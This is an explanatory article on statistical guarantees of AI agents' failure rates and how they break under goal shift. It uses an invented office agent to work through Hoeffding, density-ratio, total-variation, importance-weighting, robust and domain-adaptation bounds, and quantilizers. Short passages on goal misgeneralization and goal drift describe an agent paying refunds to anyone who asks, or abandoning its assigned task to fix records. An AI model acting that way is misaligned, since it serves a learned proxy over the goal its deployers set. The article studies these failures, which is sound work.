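# When guarantees of an AI agent's competence fail because its goals have changed

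## What a competence guarantee promises, and for which goals

A competence guarantee states, with a given level of confidence, that an AI agent's failure rate stays below a given limit over a given set or distribution of goals. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages or changing records. Companies that build or deploy agents usually estimate how often an agent will fail by testing it on a sample of tasks, counting the failures, and using statistics to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate for untested tasks. For example, they might conclude with 95% confidence that the agent will fail on no more than 5% of requests.

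The ceiling applies to tasks that come from the same source as the sample. Once the agent is in use, other people choose its tasks, and they may choose ones that were rare or absent in the tests. The agent can then fail far more often than the guarantee allows, even though the agent has not changed and the statistics were correct.

### Goals and where they come from

The theory behind these guarantees concerns goal-conditioned agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent as a policy, π, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far, including the agent's observations, and returns the next action. An assistant that follows written instructions fits this description, with the instruction as the goal. Given the same customer record, it acts differently when told to close the account than when told to correct a spelling.

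The simplest goal specifies a set of desired states of the world and when to reach them: now, at the next step, or at some point in the future. Longer goals combine several of these as sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal may also allow alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a faulty machine or finds an engineer and reports the fault. Each goal is either achieved or not, so the agent's failure rate is the share of goals it does not achieve, weighted by how often they occur.

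The weights come from a probability distribution. The developer drew the goals and situations for training or testing from the demonstration distribution (S, for source). The goals and situations that the agent meets in use follow the deployment distribution (T, for target). A goal shift is a difference between the goals in S and the goals in T.

For example, an imaginary office agent handles customers' requests for a company. The demonstration distribution contains three kinds of request.

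| Kind of request | Share of requests | Failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 70% | 1% | 7 |
| Address change | 25% | 2% | 5 |
| Contract amendment | 5% | 40% | 20 |
| All requests | 100% | 3.2% | 32 |

Contract amendments make up one request in twenty but produce 20 of the 32 failures. The overall failure rate of 3.2% is accurate for all requests together, but it is a poor estimate of the risk for any single request, because a refund request has a 1% chance of failure and a contract amendment has a 40% chance.

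### Goal shift, goal drift and goal misgeneralization

Goal shift is a change in the requests the agent receives. If the company's sales team starts sending all its contract work to the office agent, amendments become more common, but the agent handles each kind of request as well or as badly as before.

Goal drift, by contrast, happens when an agent strays from its assigned goal during a run. For example, the office agent might find inconsistencies in the customer's file halfway through a contract amendment, start correcting them, and never send the amendment for signature. The request itself is ordinary. If the test runs were as long and as cluttered as the real ones, the developer has already counted such failures, and the guarantee covers them.

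In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a goal that coincides with the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose every customer who asked for a refund in the demonstrations was also entitled to one. An agent that learned to pay whoever asks would pass the same tests as an agent that learned to pay whoever is entitled. They would behave differently only when customers without a valid claim began to ask for refunds. The fault would have been there from the start, but more test tasks of the old sort would not have revealed it.

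The three problems need different remedies. Longer and messier test runs can expose goal drift, and more varied demonstrations can expose a misgeneralized goal. Goal shift can break the guarantee even for an agent with neither fault. The office agent, for example, has a fixed failure rate on each kind of request, and only the mix of requests can change.

### From a test to a ceiling

Suppose the developer keeps 1,000 tasks out of training, all of them random draws from the demonstration distribution, and the agent fails on 32. The observed rate of 3.2% is an estimate, and the sample may have been a lucky one. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how much luck can matter. For n independent outcomes that each lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the observed average falls short of the true average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²).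 The developer sets this probability at 5% and solves for t:

t = √(ln 20 / 2n) = √(2.996 / 2,000) ≈ 0.039

Adding 3.9 percentage points to the observed 3.2% failure rate gives the guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the office agent fails on at most about 7.1% of requests. The 95% confidence means that if the developer repeated the test many times with fresh samples and calculated a ceiling each time, at least 95% of those ceilings would be above the true failure rate.

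The 7.1% ceiling is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality uses almost no information about the outcomes. An exact binomial calculation from the number of failures would give about 4.3%. More data also lowers the ceiling, but slowly, since halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. With the same observed failure rate, the developer would need about 4,600 tasks to bring the Hoeffding ceiling down to 5%.

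The calculation doesn't require knowing how the agent works or how many kinds of request exist, so it is usable for large neural networks that nobody fully understands. But it depends on four assumptions.

The tasks must be drawn independently. If the 1,000 tasks came from 50 customers with 20 near-identical requests each, and the agent handled either all or none of each customer's requests, the test would in effect contain only 50 outcomes. The margin would then be 17 points and the ceiling above 20%. Developers also lose this protection if they keep adjusting the agent until it does well on these tasks.

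A competence guarantee applies only if the agent in use is the one that was tested, and an agent is more than its underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that share one underlying model, one of which, Fable, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. According to the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, many queries that these safeguards flag go automatically to less capable models. If a user's questions move towards biology, a different system may therefore answer more of them under the same product name, in which case the change in goals also changes the agent.

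Someone must be able to tell success from failure. That is simple for an address change but hard for skilled work. The Remote Labor Index, for example, is a benchmark of real freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animated advertisements and web applications, in which human judges compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human judges with an automated one. The researchers tuned the automated judge on the work of four earlier models, whose combined success rate, as judged by humans, was 3.3%. The tuning did not carry over to the work of two newer models: the automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where human judges accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where they accepted 8.33%.

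Errors of this kind carry over into the guarantee. If the check on the office agent's work missed half of all failures, 32 recorded failures would mean about 64 real ones, and the correct Hoeffding ceiling on the failure rate would be 10.3%.

Finally, the requests in use must follow the demonstration distribution. A developer can control how it draws the sample, which version of the agent runs, and how carefully somebody checks the results, but users and deployers choose the requests. A larger test does not remove this condition. A million held-out tasks would bring the ceiling to within about 0.1 points of the observed rate, but the ceiling would still apply only to a stream of requests in which 5% are contract amendments.

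### For every goal, on average, or for most goals

Hoeffding's inequality bounds an average. Theorems about capable agents use several forms of guarantee, which differ in how much they depend on the distribution of goals. The forms below all concern regret, which is how far an agent's chance of success falls short of the best achievable chance. If we assume that a perfect agent could complete every request, the office agent's regret on each kind of request equals its failure rate.

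The strictest form holds for every goal in a set. In Richens and colleagues' definition of a bounded goal-conditioned agent, every goal up to a maximum depth n must satisfy

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable chance of success

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. No weights appear here, so a rare goal counts as much as a common one. For the office agent the smallest δ that works is 40%, because of the contract amendments, and it would still be 40% if amendments were one request in a million.

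*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes less. It defines normalized regret as 1 − V/V\*, where V is the agent's chance of success and V\* is the best achievable one, and bounds only the average regret over a distribution of goals. With the weights of the demonstration distribution, the office agent's average regret is 3.2%. This figure depends heavily on the weights, and would be 14.3% if refunds, address changes and amendments were weighted equally. Nayebi's theorem for fully observed environments uses equal weights, averaging over a family of diagnostic tests.

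A guarantee can also hold for most goals. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, study agents that plan with abstract actions, such as a robot arm picking up a block. They call an agent (n, ζ, δ)-optimal if, for a task of depth n that one draws at random,

probability that regret exceeds ζ < δ

Here δ is a share of tasks, whereas Richens and colleagues use it for the shortfall on a single goal. With ζ at 5%, only contract amendments exceed the limit, so the office agent meets the definition for any δ above 5%.

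| Form of guarantee | Quantity it bounds | Value for the office agent under S |
|---|---|---|
| For every goal | Regret on the worst goal | 40% |
| On average | Mean regret, weighted by frequency | 3.2% |
| For most goals, ζ = 5% | Share of goals with regret above 5% | 5% |
| For most goals, ζ = 1% | Share of goals with regret above 1% | 30% |

A guarantee for most goals doesn't limit how badly the agent does on the rest. If the office agent failed on every contract amendment, its average regret would rise to 6.2%, but its entry for ζ = 5% would not change. A bound on the average limits the total amount of failure, but not which goals the failures fall on.

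A bound on average regret implies a bound on the share of goals with high regret, and vice versa, but the conversion loses precision. An average regret of 3.2% implies that at most 64% of goals have regret above 5%, because a larger share would push the average over 3.2%. This bound is correct but nearly useless, because the real share is 5%. In the other direction, if 5% of goals have regret above 5%, the average can be at most 9.75%, which would require regret of 100% on those goals and 5% on all the rest.

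Only the guarantee for every goal still holds after any change in how often the goals occur, because it does not depend on their distribution. It does not cover goals outside the set. Richens and colleagues define the set as all combinations of sub-goals up to depth n, so deeper goals are excluded. The guarantee is also very hard to establish, because the set contains far more goals than anyone could test and a random sample can always miss the worst one. Even with only three kinds of request, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 contract amendments, and 20 failures among these give a Hoeffding upper bound of 57% on the failure rate for that kind. Richens and colleagues use the guarantee as the premise of a theorem about what a competent agent must know about its environment, and they note that their proof needs it only for a small subset of goals.

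The figure for the worst goal also depends on how finely one divides the goals. The office agent might fail at random on 40% of amendments, or it might always fail on the same 40%, such as those that involve a foreign subsidiary. Suppose that all its failures, including those on refunds and address changes, are on requests that it would get wrong every time. If each request counts as its own goal, regret on the worst goal is 100%, the average is still 3.2%, and the share of goals with regret above 5% falls from 5% to 3.2%. Trying each task once does not distinguish random failures from consistent ones, so a developer who wants a guarantee for most goals has to try the same goals repeatedly.

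The papers also define regret differently. Richens and colleagues, like Nayebi, measure it as a ratio, dividing the agent's shortfall by the best achievable chance of success. Khetarpal and colleagues measure it as a difference, which is the shortfall itself. The two measures agree when a perfect agent always succeeds, and diverge when even the best agent sometimes fails. Suppose, unlike in the example, that customers refuse to sign a quarter of all amendments whatever the agent does. The best achievable chance is then 75%, the office agent succeeds 60% of the time, and its regret is 20% as a ratio and 15 percentage points as a difference. In a more extreme case, if an agent never achieves a goal that the best agent achieves 5% of the time, its regret is 100% as a ratio but only 5 points as a difference, which is within the limit for ζ = 5%.

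Nobody knows the best achievable chance of success for most office work, so developers count failures instead. This gives a valid upper bound on average regret, because the failure rate is never smaller than the regret in either sense. The 7.1% ceiling on the office agent's failure rate is therefore also a ceiling on its average regret.

### What the scores of current models measure

Published benchmark scores are averages over a set of tasks and should be read the same way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that are not steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and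 all the variants in a family, and reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough. These models could do the tasks but did not do them every time, so a single-try score would mislead a user who needs the same job done daily without a mistake.

The 96% to 98% range also reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which makes the set harder than a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, much as contract amendments account for most of the office agent's failures. Kelly and colleagues restricted the benchmark to single exchanges, so its results do not directly measure the reliability of an agent that works through many steps.

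A model can score very differently on different sets of tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of mostly graduate-level questions from many disciplines, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Models can also rank differently from one set of tasks to another. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam (65.6% to 57.2%) but lower on the Remote Labor Index (17.9% to 20.8%).

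Some of the gap between Fable 5.2's two scores comes from the scoring. The reviewer instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) call for questions with a precise and objectively correct answer. On the Remote Labor Index, work succeeds if human judges consider it at least as good as a professional's. We therefore can't tell from the two percentages how much harder the freelance projects are. Scoring can matter even when the tasks stay the same. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% under a scoring rubric but trails it by 1785 to 1800 in Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons.

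An organisation that wants to know how an agent will do on its own work can test the agent on a sample of that work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its general capabilities index. For Epoch AI, these tasks are much closer to the deployment distribution than an exam is, at least as long as its staff keep needing the same kinds of work.

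## How far the failure rate can rise when the mix of goals changes

The simplest goal shift changes how often each goal occurs but not how well the agent handles it. Kouw and Loog (2018) call this covariate shift in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, and give the example of a survey on whether a city is overpopulated. An interviewer who stands on the main square meets mostly people from the crowded centre, so even if everyone answers honestly, the share of "yes" answers is too high for the city as a whole.

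Suppose the sales team starts sending its contract work to the office agent, so that amendments rise from 5% to 40% of requests.

| Kind of request | Share in demonstrations | Share in deployment | Density ratio | Failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 deployment requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 70% | 40% | 0.57 | 1% | 4 |
| Address change | 25% | 20% | 0.8 | 2% | 4 |
| Contract amendment | 5% | 40% | 8 | 40% | 160 |

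The overall failure rate rises from 3.2% to 16.8%. Anyone who knows the new mix and the failure rate for each kind of request can calculate this. A developer who has only the overall rate of 3.2% can still calculate how high it could rise.

### Two bounds from the overall failure rate

Let f(g) be the agent's failure rate on goal g, and let S(g) and T(g) be the shares of that goal in the demonstrations and in deployment. The overall failure rates are ε_S = Σ S(g) f(g) and ε_T = Σ T(g) f(g).

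The total variation distance, TV(S, T), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For the office agent, that event is the arrival of a contract amendment, and the distance is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. Subtracting one failure rate from the other gives

ε_T − ε_S = Σ [T(g) − S(g)] f(g) ≤ TV(S, T)

because f(g) lies between 0 and 1. The sum is largest if the agent always fails on the goals that have become more common and never on the others, and in that case it equals the total variation distance. Deployment failure is therefore at most 3.2% + 35% = 38.2%.

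The density ratio, w(g) = T(g)/S(g), leads to a different bound. If M is the largest ratio for any goal, then

ε_T = Σ S(g) w(g) f(g) ≤ M × Σ S(g) f(g) = M × ε_S

For the office agent M is 8, so deployment failure is at most 8 × 3.2% = 25.6%.

From the overall failure rate alone, a developer cannot guarantee a failure rate below 25.6% under the new mix. An agent could handle every refund and address change correctly but fail on 64% of amendments. Its overall failure rate in the demonstrations would also be 3.2%. Under the new mix, where amendments make up 40% of requests, it would fail on 64% of that 40%, or exactly 25.6% of all requests. A developer who counted 32 failures in 1,000 tasks without recording which kinds of task failed cannot tell this agent from the one in the table.

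The total-variation bound adds to the failure rate and the density-ratio bound multiplies it, so the total-variation bound is lower when the agent fails often. For this change of mix, the two bounds are equal at a failure rate of 5%. The developer's 95% confidence ceiling of 7.1% is above that, and it gives a deployment ceiling of about 57% by the density ratio and 42% by total variation. Both are valid, so the developer can quote the lower one.

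Both calculations depend on how finely the developer divides the requests. Suppose the office agent always fails on amendments that involve a foreign subsidiary, which were 2% of requests in the demonstrations, and never fails on other amendments. If all the sales team's contracts involve foreign subsidiaries, such amendments rise to 40% of requests and the agent fails 40.8% of the time, which is more than either bound seemed to allow. The inequalities still hold, but the developer put the wrong numbers into them. The largest ratio is 20, not 8, and the total variation distance is 0.38, not 0.35, so the correct bounds are 64% and 41.2%. A ratio for broad categories is safe to use only if the mix of requests within each category stays the same.

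*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a rule for stopping an optimization program early. If the result stays within tolerance with probability at least 1 − α on problems like those used for calibration, that probability is at least 1 − α − ρ on problems from any distribution within a total variation distance of ρ from the calibration distribution. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) certifies the probability that a policy reaches a chosen level of performance on a new task from the same distribution as the test tasks. The certificate accounts for the limited number of tasks and of tries at each. Since it limits a probability over tasks, a user could extend it to a new mix of tasks with either bound.

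The mix can shift considerably even within one benchmark. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses CLINC, a collection of user queries. Some of these are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the categories a system is supposed to handle. Out-of-scope queries make up 6.25% of the paper's evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test set. The density ratio is 2.9 and the total variation distance is 0.12. If only the balance between the two groups differs, a system that fails on 2% of the pool could fail on at most 5.8% of the official test set.

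The total-variation bound is pessimistic because it counts every difference between the two mixes of goals, including those that may not affect how often the agent fails. Domain-adaptation theory often replaces total variation with a smaller distance, the HΔH-divergence, which counts only differences in how often two of the policies under consideration would disagree.

### Requests that the demonstrations never contained

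Now suppose that customers start asking the office agent to erase their personal data. These deletion requests make up 10% of the new total, and the other three kinds of request keep their old proportions among the remaining 90%. The demonstrations included no deletion requests, so the density ratio for them is 0.10 divided by zero, which is infinite, and the density-ratio bound sets no limit on the failure rate.

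The old guarantee has no information about deletion requests. If the agent never fails on them, its overall failure rate is 2.9%, and if it always fails on them, the rate is 12.9%. The total variation distance is still finite, at 0.10, and gives a bound of 13.2%, but only because the calculation effectively counts every deletion request as a failure.

Very rare requests cause almost the same problem. If one in 10,000 requests in the demonstrations had been a deletion request, the ratio would be 1,000, and a test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of containing no deletion requests.

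An agent can fail on everything that is new. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a classifier learned to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The low digits were green and the high digits red in the training images, and the colours were swapped in the test images. The classifier learned to go by colour, so it was perfect on the training images and failed on the test images. The researchers then mixed the two sets in various proportions. The training distribution contains no colour-swapped images, so the total variation distance between it and a mixture equals the share of swapped images in the mixture. The error rate of a classifier that goes entirely by colour also equals that share, so the total-variation bound is exact for such a classifier.

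### Estimating the new failure rate from old results

A developer who has kept the individual test results can estimate the new failure rate instead of bounding it. Importance weighting multiplies each old result by the density ratio of its goal:

estimated deployment failure = (1/n) × Σ w(gᵢ) × (1 if the agent failed on task i, otherwise 0)

Suppose the agent failed on 7 refunds, 5 address changes and 20 amendments in the test of 1,000 tasks. After weighting, these count as 4, 4 and 160 failures, which gives a failure rate of 16.8%. The method needs only the old test results and the new mix of goals. According to Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, the estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repeated tests would equal the true deployment failure rate.

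A single estimate can be far off, however, because a few results receive most of the weight. Four more failures on amendments would have raised the estimate from 16.8% to 20%. Its standard error, the typical distance from the true value, is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for a new test of 1,000 tasks from the deployment mix. The 1,000 old results therefore give an estimate only about as precise as 110 new ones would.

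The uncertainty also affects any ceiling. Each weighted outcome now lies between 0 and 8, so the margin from Hoeffding's inequality grows eightfold, from 3.9 to 31 points, and the 95% ceiling is about 48%. Cortes and colleagues prove a sharper bound that also uses the average squared weight, d = Σ T(g)²/S(g). With confidence 1 − δ, the margin is at most

2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2d ln(1/δ)/n)

For the office agent, d is about 3.6, the margin is 16 points, and the ceiling is 33%. This ceiling is tighter than the 42% the developer could get from the overall test result, because the calculation accounts for which requests failed.

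Large ratios can make importance weighting useless. Cortes and colleagues consider a source and a target that both follow a bell curve around the same centre, with the target ten times as wide. The source covers the middle of the target well, but a sample from it contains very few points far from the centre, and their weights are so large that they outweigh all the others. In a related experiment, they trained a classifier with importance weights. When the spread of the source was 0.3 times that of the target, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples, whereas at 0.75 times the classifier learned quickly.

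Importance weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every goal that occurs in deployment must have some chance of occurring in the tests. The deletion requests have no old results to multiply, so the sum leaves them out. The estimate would be 2.9%, the same as if the agent never failed on a deletion request, and the developer could not tell from the calculation that anything was missing. The developer therefore has to compare the incoming requests with the test tasks first, using statistical tests that estimate the mix.

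Even with perfect overlap and exact ratios, the method can correct only for changes in how often each goal occurs. If a new contract template makes amendments harder, the office agent's failure rate rises even though the mix of goals stays the same. All the ratios then equal 1, so weighting changes nothing. Kouw and Loog call this concept shift, and say that adapting to it is impossible without labelled examples from the new setting.

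*Available Guardrails* illustrates both cases with a system that answers a query only when it is confident enough. When out-of-scope queries rose to 30% of the total, the share of its answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Recalibrating with exact weights brought this back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of queries. In separate runs, the queries stayed the same and 5% of the outcomes changed, so density ratios did not help. Fresh labels brought accuracy back to 91.3%, but the system answered roughly half as many queries as before.

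### Guarantees for every mix within a set distance

A developer usually issues a guarantee before anyone knows the new mix of goals. A distributionally robust guarantee therefore covers every mix within a set distance of the one in the demonstrations. The density-ratio bound gives a simple guarantee of this kind, that the office agent will fail on at most 25.6% of requests as long as no goal becomes more than eight times as common as it was in the demonstrations.

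Weber and colleagues measure the shift by the Hellinger distance instead. It depends on the overlap between two distributions, c = Σ √(S(g) T(g)), which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no goal in common. The distance is √(1 − c). For a large enough overlap, every distribution within that distance satisfies

ε_T ≤ ε_S + 2c√(1 − c²) × √(ε_S(1 − ε_S)) + (1 − c²)(1 − 2ε_S)

In the office example, the overlap is 0.894, the distance is 0.33, and the ceiling on the failure rate is 36.1%. The only information about the agent that the formula requires is its failure rate. Weber and colleagues applied their method to EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark.

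*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) presents an earlier method that covers every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move between situations to turn one distribution into the other. Weber and colleagues point out that this certificate needs a smooth model and is practical only for small networks. To apply it to an office agent, someone would also have to define the distance between tasks such as issuing a refund and amending a contract.

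The main drawback of a robust guarantee is its high upper bound on the failure rate. The table compares three measures of the change from the 70/25/5 mix to the 40/20/40 mix.

| Measure of the shift | Ceiling if demonstration failure is 3.2% | Ceiling if it is 7.1% | Ceiling if it is 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of at most 8 | 25.6% | 57% | 0% |
| Hellinger distance of at most 0.33 | 36.1% | 45% | 20% |
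| Total variation distance of at most 0.35 | 38.2% | 42% | 35% |

Under the last two measures, the ceiling on the failure rate is 20% or 35% even for an agent that never fails in the demonstrations, because the distributions they cover include some with entirely new kinds of request. The density-ratio measure allows a guarantee of at most 5% failure, but only if the agent's failure rate in the demonstrations is at most 0.625%. To establish that with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 480 test tasks without a failure.

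These ceilings are usually well above the actual error. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 altered mixes of classes from an image benchmark and a set of Yelp reviews, including mixes with classes missing or added. The error stayed clearly below the certified ceiling. They attribute the gap partly to random mixes rarely hitting the worst case, and partly to the certificate also covering shifts other than changes in class frequency.

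Protecting a guarantee against shifts can also make a model's answers vaguer. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) studies models that return a set of possible answers, which should contain the right one with, say, 95% probability. On nine datasets, ordinary sets often fell short of 95% after even small shifts. The paper's method enlarges the sets until they reach the target under every distribution within a chosen distance of the original one.

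The guarantee holds only if the real shift is no larger than the distance the developer chose in advance, but customers determine the real shift. The developer must choose a distance large enough that the guarantee doesn't soon lapse, but small enough that the ceiling on the failure rate is still useful. Cauchois and colleagues call this choice a longstanding problem and describe their own method of estimating the distance as heuristic. Setting the distance to zero, which assumes no shift, is rarely safe. They cite an attempt to rebuild the test sets of two image benchmarks by the original procedures, in which published models had error rates 50% to 100% higher on the new sets.

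In robotics, engineers can sometimes enforce a limit on the distance. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) combines a policy learned from expert demonstrations with a second controller that corrects for disturbances and errors in the model of the machine. Under assumptions about the dynamics, this controller keeps the distribution of the machine's states within a known Wasserstein distance of the intended one. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) also uses such a distance during training, where a simulated drone learns to match the expert under the worst distribution of states near the expert's path. Both papers deal with shifts in the machine's states rather than changes in its goals.

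A deployer can limit which requests reach the agent, even though nothing limits what customers ask for. Suppose the company passes surplus requests to its staff, so that amendments never exceed 10% of the agent's work and address changes never exceed 50%. If the agent receives only the three known kinds of request, and the contents of each kind stay the same, then no density ratio can exceed 2 and the agent's failure rate cannot exceed 6.4%.

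### Quantilizers: the same inequality for actions

The density-ratio bound also underlies the quantilizer, a proposed design for safer agents that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented at a workshop in 2016. An agent that maximizes a score that omits something people care about may choose a strange action that scores very well and does great harm. A quantilizer instead starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people would take in the same situation. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

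A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. For any cost that is never negative, whether or not anyone has written it down, the derivation for goals therefore carries over:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), sampling from the top 10% of actions costs at most 10 times as much as following the trusted distribution, and sampling from the top 1% costs at most 100 times as much.

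Suppose human clerks skip the legal review on 0.1% of contract amendments. An agent that samples from the top tenth of the clerks' actions skips it at most 1% of the time. It reaches 1% if the score rewards speed, so that every skipped review ranks in the top tenth. Similarly, the office agent reaches 25.6% when all its failures fall on amendments. An agent that always took the fastest action would skip every review.

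A quantilizer changes the distribution of actions, whereas goal shift changes the distribution of requests. The quantilizer's designer chooses q, so the largest ratio of an action's new probability to its trusted probability is known in advance, and actions that never occur in the trusted distribution remain impossible. An ordinary maximizer has no such limit. *when to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that an agent with any chance of taking an action outside the trusted distribution has no guarantee, since that action could be arbitrarily harmful.

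The bound keeps expected harm low only if it is already low under the trusted distribution. If ordinary actions often have large hidden harms offset by equally large hidden benefits, the expected harm is high even before the agent multiplies it by up to 1/q, and selecting by score may not preserve the benefits. Taylor also found that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. An agent that makes three separate choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as in the trusted distribution. The expected harm is still at most 10 times as large if the harms of the three actions simply add up, but it can be 1,000 times as large if the harm comes from their combination.

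## What domain-adaptation bounds say about new goals

A total-variation bound, such as the 38.2% for the office agent, also counts harmless changes. For example, customers may start writing longer messages that the agent handles just as well. Domain adaptation is the branch of learning theory that studies how a model performs when the data in use differ from the training data. Its bounds leave out some harmless changes.

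The best-known bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers that give one of two answers, such as a spam filter that learned from one group of users' email and now has to sort a new user's. If H is the class of all classifiers that the training method could produce, then every classifier h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

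Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of answers that h gets wrong in the demonstrations and in deployment. The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees in S and how often it disagrees in T. The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of demonstration error and deployment error that any single classifier in H can reach. Measuring λ requires checked answers from deployment, but it is easy to calculate in an invented example.

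### The bound for two of the office agent's decisions

The office agent has to decide whether to ask a customer for proof of identity. The company wants proof for any request that involves money, which includes refunds and contract amendments but not address changes. Let H be the set of four rules that depend only on whether a request involves money: always ask, never ask, ask if it does, and ask if it does not. Two rules from H may disagree on all requests, on none, only on those that involve money, or only on those that don't.

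When the sales team's contract work arrives, the share of requests that involve money rises only from 75% to 80%, so half the divergence is 0.05. The total variation distance is larger, at 0.35, because most of the shift replaces refunds with amendments, which every rule in H treats alike. One of the four rules is always right, so λ is 0 and the bound limits the rise in any rule's error rate to 5 percentage points.

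The bound is less favourable if the agent has to decide which requests to send to the legal department. Only amendments need to go there. The four rules still have the same divergence, but none of them gets this decision right for every request. The best one never sends anything to legal, which is wrong for 5% of requests in the demonstrations and 40% in deployment, so λ is 0.45. A larger class, whose rules can treat each kind of request differently, contains a perfect rule, so λ is 0. However, two rules in this class can disagree on amendments alone, which raises half the divergence to 0.35.

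| Decision | What the rules in H depend on | Half the divergence | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for proof of identity | Whether the request involves money | 0.05 | 0 |
| Send to the legal department | Whether the request involves money | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Send to the legal department | The kind of request | 0.35 | 0 |

Half the divergence is never larger than the total variation distance, and the two are equal when the class is rich enough for some pair of rules to disagree on exactly the requests that have become more common. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two samples so mixed that no straight line separates them. Their divergence is low for straight-line classifiers and much higher for curved ones. The divergence's advantage over total variation is therefore greatest for simple models. A large neural network can represent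 so many rules that its divergence may be close to the total variation distance.

### The proof

The proof compares h with h\*, the classifier in H with the lowest joint error. Let ε_S(h, h\*) be the share of demonstration requests on which h and h\* disagree, and ε_T(h, h\*) the share of deployment requests on which they disagree.

If h gives a wrong answer in deployment, then either h\* is wrong too or the two classifiers disagree. This is the triangle inequality for classification errors, and it gives

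ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h\*) + ε_T(h, h\*)

Both classifiers belong to H, so the definition of the divergence limits how much more often they can disagree in deployment than in the demonstrations:

ε_T(h, h\*) ≤ ε_S(h, h\*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T)

In the demonstrations, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is the triangle inequality again:

ε_S(h, h\*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*)

Putting these together gives

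ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*)

and the last two terms add up to λ.

The proof uses h\* because nobody knows which deployment requests h gets wrong, so S and T can't be compared directly on those requests. Comparing S with T through h\* involves only the answers of two classifiers, which anyone can compute without knowing the right answers, but this adds the errors of h\* to the bound twice, once for each distribution.

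### Estimating the divergence without checking any outcomes

Total variation is hard to use for free-text requests because almost every message is unique. Two samples will share hardly any messages even if they come from the same distribution, so a naive comparison would put the distance near 1. Ben-David and colleagues note that no method can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The HΔH-divergence can be estimated from finite samples if the hypothesis class is not too rich.

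To estimate it, one takes equally many old and new requests and trains a second classifier, a separator, to tell which are which. For the best possible separator,

half the divergence = 1 − (share of old requests it takes for new + share of new requests it takes for old)

In the office example, the best separator labels all amendments as new and everything else as old. It mislabels 5% of the old requests and 60% of the new ones, so the estimated divergence is 1 − (0.05 + 0.60) = 0.35. If the two samples looked identical, the best separator could only guess, its two error rates would add up to 1, and the divergence would be 0. In the formal version, the separator must be a rule of the form "h and h′ disagree on this request" for some h and h′ in H.

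A finite sample requires a correction. With m requests from each distribution and confidence 1 − δ, the bound grows by

4 × √((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

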